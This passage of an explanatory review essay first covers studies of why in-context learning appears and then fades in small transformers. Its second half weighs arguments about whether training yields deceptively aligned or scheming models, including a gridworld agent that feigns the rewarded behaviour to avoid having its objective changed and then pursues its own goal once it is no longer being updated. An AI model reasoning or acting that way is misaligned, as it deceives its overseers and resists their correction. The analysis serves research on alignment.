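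The timing also differs from grokking, where the efficient circuit develops slowly. Here the supposedly efficient circuit develops first. Efficiency does not predict the speed of learning, so the conjecture leaves open why in-context learning appears at all in a network that later loses it. The evidence that in-context learning is more efficient is also indirect. Singh and colleagues inferred its smaller norm from the same weight decay effect that the conjecture is meant to explain. An independent test would compare the norms of the two circuits at equal logits, as Varma and colleagues did for modular addition.

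### Two strategies that share a layer

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of a smaller network to find out why the temporary strategy appears. The transformer had two attention layers with eight heads each and no feedforward layers. It learned 12,800 characters from inputs with two labelled examples and a query.

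The network ended up using its weights to choose between the labels in its input, a strategy Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning, or constrained recall for short. When the correct label appeared beside the wrong drawing, the network preferred it to the other label in the input 98.7% of the time. When the query's label did not appear in the input, the network was right only 0.08% of the time, so it was not using pure recall.

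They then swapped layers between versions of the network saved at different points in training. Giving earlier versions the final second layer hardly changed their behaviour, except at the very start of training. Freezing the first layer stopped the change in strategy. So the second-layer induction heads stayed in use, but the first-layer heads began passing them different information. At first, each label's position carried a record of the drawing before it, but later it carried information about the label itself, which the researchers believe represents a typical drawing of that character. In both cases, the second layer finds the label that matches the query and copies it.

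This sharing helps in-context learning to develop. When the researchers randomised the pairings in every input, so that only in-context learning could work, a new network made little progress for a long time, but one given the second layer from a fully trained network learned quickly.

That second layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so they repeated the test with layers from a network trained only on inputs that constrained recall could solve. Layers saved between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training also worked, but earlier and later ones did not. Training towards constrained recall therefore builds a part that in-context learning can use until that part becomes too specialised. Constrained recall does not depend on in-context learning in the same way, since blocking in-context learning had little effect on its development.

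Singh and colleagues summarise the interaction in a small model with the loss

(copying error + μ) × recall error + competition penalty

Each strategy is a product of three vectors, and the two strategies share two of them. The third vector has 20 numbers for copying and 160 for recall, so recall develops more slowly. The competition penalty raises the loss when the network keeps both unshared vectors. The number μ is the part of the copying error that training cannot remove. If μ is above zero, the loss reaches its minimum only when recall is perfect, so copying appears early and then disappears. If μ is zero, copying usually develops first and stays.

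According to the model, in-context learning should last if the query and its matching example are exactly the same drawing. With this change, it persisted in the small transformer. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer transformer, although it had only partly faded in the ordinary run used for comparison. The researchers changed only the data, so this is good evidence that imperfect matching, rather than a larger norm, causes in-context learning to fade.

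### Known and unknown regression tasks

The same reversal happens in a problem where researchers can calculate what each strategy should predict. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict a target number from examples in the input. Each target was a weighted sum of eight input numbers plus noise. The weights, called the task, stayed the same within a sequence and came from a fixed list during training.

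A memorising strategy averages the tasks on the list, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. A general strategy, ridge regression, estimates the task from the examples without using the list. Suppose there is only one input number and the list contains two slopes, 1 and 3. With Carroll and colleagues' noise level, the estimates would be:

| Examples (input, output) | True slope | Ridge estimate | Memorising estimate |
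|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2.6) | 3 | 2.31 | 3.00 |
| (1, 2.1), (2, 3.9) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.34 |

Memorising does better than ridge regression when the slope is on the list, as it always is during training, but worse when the slope is new. Neither method can predict the noise, so neither fits the data perfectly.

Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps without weight decay. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the network began to memorise. The rise began after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128. With 362 or more tasks, the network stayed close to ridge regression until the end of training.

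One explanation uses the free-energy formula and treats training time as the amount of data, so the simpler solution is favoured early in training and the more accurate one later. Adding tasks should delay the switch by making memorising more complex and reducing its accuracy advantage.

Their measurements mostly agree. The difference in loss shrank as the number of tasks grew. The local learning coefficient of the memorising networks, a measure of complexity, rose past that of ridge regression at about the point where the temporary stage first appeared. The coefficient unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks only approximated the memorising strategy.

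The theory also predicts that networks trained on any finite list will eventually memorise it. Networks with long lists did not, and Carroll and colleagues could not determine whether they needed more training, lacked capacity or did not follow the Bayesian rule. This trade-off also does not explain grokking, where the later solution is the simpler one.

### Predicting when the switch happens

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) turned the trade-off into numerical predictions. It studied regression, a version of the character task, and sequences of balls drawn from an urn. In the urn task, a memorising strategy is to work out which training urn the balls probably came from, while a general strategy is to count the balls of each type drawn so far.

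They model the network's output as a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions. After N training steps, the weights follow from

log-odds of memorising = c × N^(1 − a) × loss advantage − extra complexity

The loss advantage is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is on the training tasks. To measure complexity, the researchers compressed the code and data that each strategy needs, then raised the compressed size to the power b. They fitted only a, b and c to the transformers' outputs.

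The predictions were close to the outputs, even for training lengths and numbers of tasks not used in the fitting. On average across many set-ups, they explained 97% of the variance in regression, had an agreement score of 0.92 in classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the outputs in the urn task.

The formula also predicts that the switch time grows faster than the number of tasks. The log-odds are zero when N^(1 − a) equals the extra complexity divided by c times the loss advantage. If a is 0.5, and doubling the number of tasks doubles the extra complexity and halves the loss advantage, the ratio becomes four times as large and the switch time 16 times as long. In the urn experiments, the switch time did grow faster than the number of tasks, although the last two switches did not happen at the predicted times.

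The close fit is weaker evidence about why networks prefer simple strategies, because Wurgaft and colleagues chose the power b, which controls how much complexity counts, to match the networks' behaviour. When they widened the feedforward layers, the networks memorised more and the fitted b fell. The change in b describes the effect of width but doesn't explain it. The researchers also acknowledge that the compressed size of a program may not reflect how complex the same strategy is to carry out in a transformer.

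Greater width can also help a model keep learning from context. When Singh and colleagues widened the internal vectors that pass between layers in their 2023 experiments, in-context learning faded more slowly. They suggest that the extra room reduced competition between the strategies. A large language model has more of both kinds of width, but none of these four studies trained one, so their results do not show which effect would dominate there. Singh and colleagues also suggest that natural language, with its many words of very unequal frequency, may delay the loss of in-context learning, since moderately unequal frequencies did so in their experiments.

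### Does the two-circuit picture survive?

The two-strategy account still holds as a description of behaviour. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted most outputs from a mixture of two strategies, but they did so without looking at the weights, so their success does not show that the network contains two separate circuits.

The picture doesn't correctly account for where the parameter norm goes when circuits share parts. Suppose the shared second layer has a squared norm of 100, and the first layer needs another 20 for copying or 60 for recall. If we count the shared layer in both circuits, their squared norms are 120 and 160, and the lookup-table formula with κ = 1 divides the strength 1.3 to 1. If we count only the unshared parts, the ratio is 3 to 1. The formula doesn't determine which count to use. It also leaves out how one strategy helps the other during training.

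The regression results may not require two competing solutions. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that the network is learning the memorising solution throughout, and that it generalises early in training because its rough version of that solution resembles the general one. In the example with two slopes, a rough version might capture the average and spread of the list but not yet the exact values 1 and 3. It would then treat new slopes much as ridge regression does, until it learned the exact values.

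That explanation suits a gradual refinement better than the change Singh and colleagues found in the character task, where first-layer heads shifted attention from one position to another. The two strategies in that task competed for control of a shared mechanism. Efficiency may help explain why weight decay preserves one of them, but predicting the switch also requires knowing how well each strategy can fit the data and which parts they share.

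## Using simplicity to predict the goals of trained models

The small transformers gave the same training answers whether they copied from the context or recalled from their weights. Some AI safety researchers see a similar ambiguity in the goals of advanced models. A model might behave well in training because good behaviour is its goal, or because it helps the model pursue some other goal later. If the training data cannot separate these cases, the outcome depends on inductive bias, the tendency of the training process to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

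### Behaving well for another reason

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) describes the problem for networks that learn to run their own search. It uses the term mesa-optimiser for a trained network that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the network, the mesa-objective. The base objective is the one that training rewards. Training selects a network for its outputs, so the mesa-objective only has to match the base objective well enough to produce good results on the training data.

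In deceptive alignment, the two objectives differ, but the model does well on the base objective to stop training from changing its own. The paper's example is an agent that makes five runs through a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can change the agent only after each of the first two runs, and if the agent has gone to B, training changes its objective to reaching A. An agent that goes to B on the first run therefore gets there only once, while one that goes to A twice and then to B gets there three times.

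This strategy makes sense only if the agent's objective extends beyond the next update to its weights, the agent has some idea of what training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end.

### Short descriptions and cheap computations

Hubinger and colleagues expect inductive bias to favour models that search if it penalises description length, and to discourage them if it penalises computation time. They use a maze to show that a general search program can have a shorter description than the solution to one particular problem. Suppose the route through a maze has 1,000 junctions, each with a left and a right turn. A list of the correct turns takes 1,000 bits, and following it takes one look-up per junction. A program that tries a turn, backs out of dead ends and tries again might take only a few hundred bits, but it could explore thousands of dead ends.

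They argue that deception could involve a similar trade-off. A model that has the base objective as its own goal must store that whole objective. A deceptive model can store a simpler goal and work out from its input what training rewards, but this takes extra computation every time it runs.

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, compares three kinds of model that all understand exactly what training rewards:

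| Kind of model | What its goal must specify | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | The whole training objective | None |
| Corrigibly aligned | Where to find the objective, such as in one person's instructions | A little, to look it up |
| Deceptively aligned | Any simple long-term goal | Working out that good behaviour now serves the goal later |

He treats a model as a combination of world knowledge, a search procedure and a goal. He assumes that all three kinds of model need the same knowledge and search procedure, so only their goals affect the comparison. A more complicated training objective lengthens the descriptions of the two aligned models but not that of the deceptive one, so he concludes that a preference for short descriptions eventually favours deception.

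This conclusion assumes that training reaches much the same solution whatever path it takes. As evidence, Hubinger cites grokking and the finding by Mingard and colleagues that SGD and random sampling find functions with similar probabilities. Both are weaker evidence than they may appear. The starting weights affected the outcome in Varma and colleagues' experiments on grokking, and SGD matched random sampling much less closely when some of the labels were random.

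Hubinger also argues that deception is likely if the path training takes does matter. Early in training, a model might pursue a rough stand-in for the training objective, such as collecting anything that looks like a gold coin. Perfecting the stand-in takes many changes, each with a smaller benefit. Once the model understands its training, extending the goal from coins now to coins for ever might improve its behaviour immediately, because good behaviour would then serve the goal. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, questions whether gradient descent could make this change in small steps that each improve performance.

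### Counting the possible goals

Carlsmith calls a model a "schemer" if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power for itself or other AIs later. He gives a counting argument that does not depend on simplicity. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly one run of the task.

1. To do well without scheming, the model needs a fairly specific goal, such as the coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself.
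2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue it.
3. More of the possible high-scoring models are therefore schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts the last step because it treats all these models as equally likely. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of each kind is a poor predictor of where he will eat.

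He adds that selection can overcome a very large ratio. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the possibilities. One hundred steps would then cancel the ratio, and a large training run may have over a million. But this works only if those steps favour models that do not scheme, because a step that rewards both kinds equally leaves the ratio unchanged.

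Carlsmith relies more on what he calls the hazy counting argument. Since many different goals could lead to scheming, he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to expect training to avoid it. He acknowledges that this argument is informal and unprincipled. Considering other factors too, he put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than a human.

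### How much a simple goal saves

To assess the simplicity argument, Carlsmith estimates how many weights a schemer would save by having a simpler goal. If a trillion-weight model uses at most 1% of its weights to represent 10,000 concepts like honesty, each concept takes about a million weights on average, or a millionth of the model.

Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty if training rewards it. The comparison should therefore count only the extra weights needed to use a concept as a goal once the model already has it. With 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. If each bit takes one weight and the non-scheming goal has a label of average length, a schemer saves at most 50 weights.

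How much a difference of 50 matters depends on why training favours simplicity. If training favours simple goals because they free weights for other work, 50 weights out of a trillion hardly matter. But under a program-length prior, a solution that is 50 bits shorter is about 10¹⁵ times as likely. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore a much better reply to the argument from freed weights than to the argument from a program-length prior. Musat's negative results for randomly weighted looped networks are a reason not to assume such a prior, but they do not rule it out for ordinary networks.

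Scheming might also need extra weights for the reasoning involved, contrary to Hubinger's assumption that the search procedure is the same. If training very strongly favoured simple goals, and maximising hydrogen were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins should end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen. Carlsmith finds this implausible. Perhaps models more easily adopt goals that are prominent in training, but that would also favour the goal that training rewards.

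The usual justification for simplicity bias doesn't easily apply to goals. A preference for simple explanations helps a model predict a world with simple patterns, but, as Carlsmith points out, there is no corresponding "true goal" for the model to discover unless some form of moral realism is correct.

### The cost of extra reasoning

Hubinger accepts that a deceptive model needs more computation, but doubts that this will prevent deception, because he thinks a strong preference for models that use little computation makes them generalise badly. His evidence comes from translation models of different sizes, among which the smallest model that fitted the training data had the worst test performance. But reducing the number of weights limits the length of a model's description as well as the amount of computation it can do, and Carlsmith uses the number of weights as a measure of simplicity.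 The result therefore does not show that the limit on computation caused the poor performance.

A schemer has to work out why good behaviour serves its goal and check for opportunities to stop behaving well. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the reasoning could be little work compared with solving a complex task.

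Under the compression account that Marty and colleagues used for features, even a slightly higher training loss can outweigh a shorter description of the model if there is enough data. Suppose scheming shortens the description by 50 bits, but the extra reasoning leaves less computation for the task and raises the loss by 0.0001 bits per example. The higher loss cancels the 50-bit saving after 500,000 examples and adds up to 5,000 bits after 50 million. But if the model has computation to spare and its loss does not rise at all, no amount of data cancels the saving.

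### The overfitting objection

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues that the same kind of counting would lead us to expect neural networks to overfit. It cites an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs, and nearly all the functions that fit the 992 training pairs give wrong answers on the rest. The network generalised anyway, so the number of bad solutions was a poor guide to what training would find.

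They trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probability of getting a schemer then depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Schemers are in the majority if we count individual goals, but the chance is 50% if we count "schemer" and "non-schemer" as the two outcomes.

Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a model has a separate slot for a goal. In their view, a network learns many habits that depend on context, and a goal is a human summary of the resulting behaviour. Even an explicit internal objective might not lead to scheming. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Generating more plans would probably turn up strange ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as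 cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, but they don't expect it to turn up a plan to hack the classifier. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

### Counting weights instead of goals

A reply below Belrose and Pope's essay calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". A solution with a short description leaves more weights free to vary, so more settings of the weights produce it, as under the volume hypothesis.

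Counting weight settings does not predict overfitting in the addition example, because storing the 992 answers separately would take about 14,000 bits, far more than a short program for addition. The best reply to the comparison with overfitting is that more data counts against memorising without necessarily counting against scheming. Each new example lengthens the description of a memorising network, but a schemer can work out the rewarded answer from what it already knows.

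However, the conclusion now depends on how long each goal's description is, which the number of goals does not determine. Suppose the rewarded goal takes 20 bits to describe, there are 2³⁰ (about a billion) scheming goals, and each extra bit of description halves a goal's probability.

| Length of each scheming goal | More probable overall |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | Scheming, by a factor of 1,024 |
| 60 bits | The rewarded goal, by a factor of 1,024 |

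Belrose and Pope are therefore right that counting the possible models that scheme and those that don't can't show which are more likely without a measure over them. But they also need evidence that the correct measure favours models that don't scheme. They point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly as the inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle cues. Networks do have this bias, but training can overcome it, as when they learn modular addition.

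They also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make the long chains of reasoning behind scheming hard to implement. This objection is weaker for a model that writes out intermediate steps, because it can then reason for longer than its layers alone would allow.

### Measuring the simplicity of a goal

The discussion below the essay cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this. Many strange goals would still have fitted the new levels, so the result counts against treating all goals as equally likely. However, this agent was not capable of scheming. Moving the coin would not rule out any scheming goal in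 a model that was, because the model could collect the coin wherever it was placed.

The arguments about scheming require different measurements. Hubinger's depends on the length of a goal's description, Carlsmith's on the number of weights needed to turn a concept into a goal, and the reply about free weights on how many settings produce each goal. All three are supported by reasoning and invented or rough figures, not by measurements of these quantities. A 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, gives the general form of the argument, which is that the more numerous kind of outcome is more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect the other. Applying this to a trained model still requires knowing how strongly training favors each kind of outcome.

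Two experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it is risky to predict a model's goal from description length alone, although neither involved a model with goals of its own. Shaw and colleagues found that training missed a solution with a description over 3,000 times shorter than the one it found, even when the training objective rewarded short descriptions. Dragutinović and colleagues changed which feature a network relied on by changing the optimiser.

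Marty and colleagues came closer to a usable measure. They found that how quickly networks learned each feature on its own predicted which one they would rely on when features competed. This method would be difficult to extend to goals. A researcher can build a dataset in which only colour or only shape is informative, but cannot isolate a scheming goal this way, because it produces the same answers in training as the rewarded goal.
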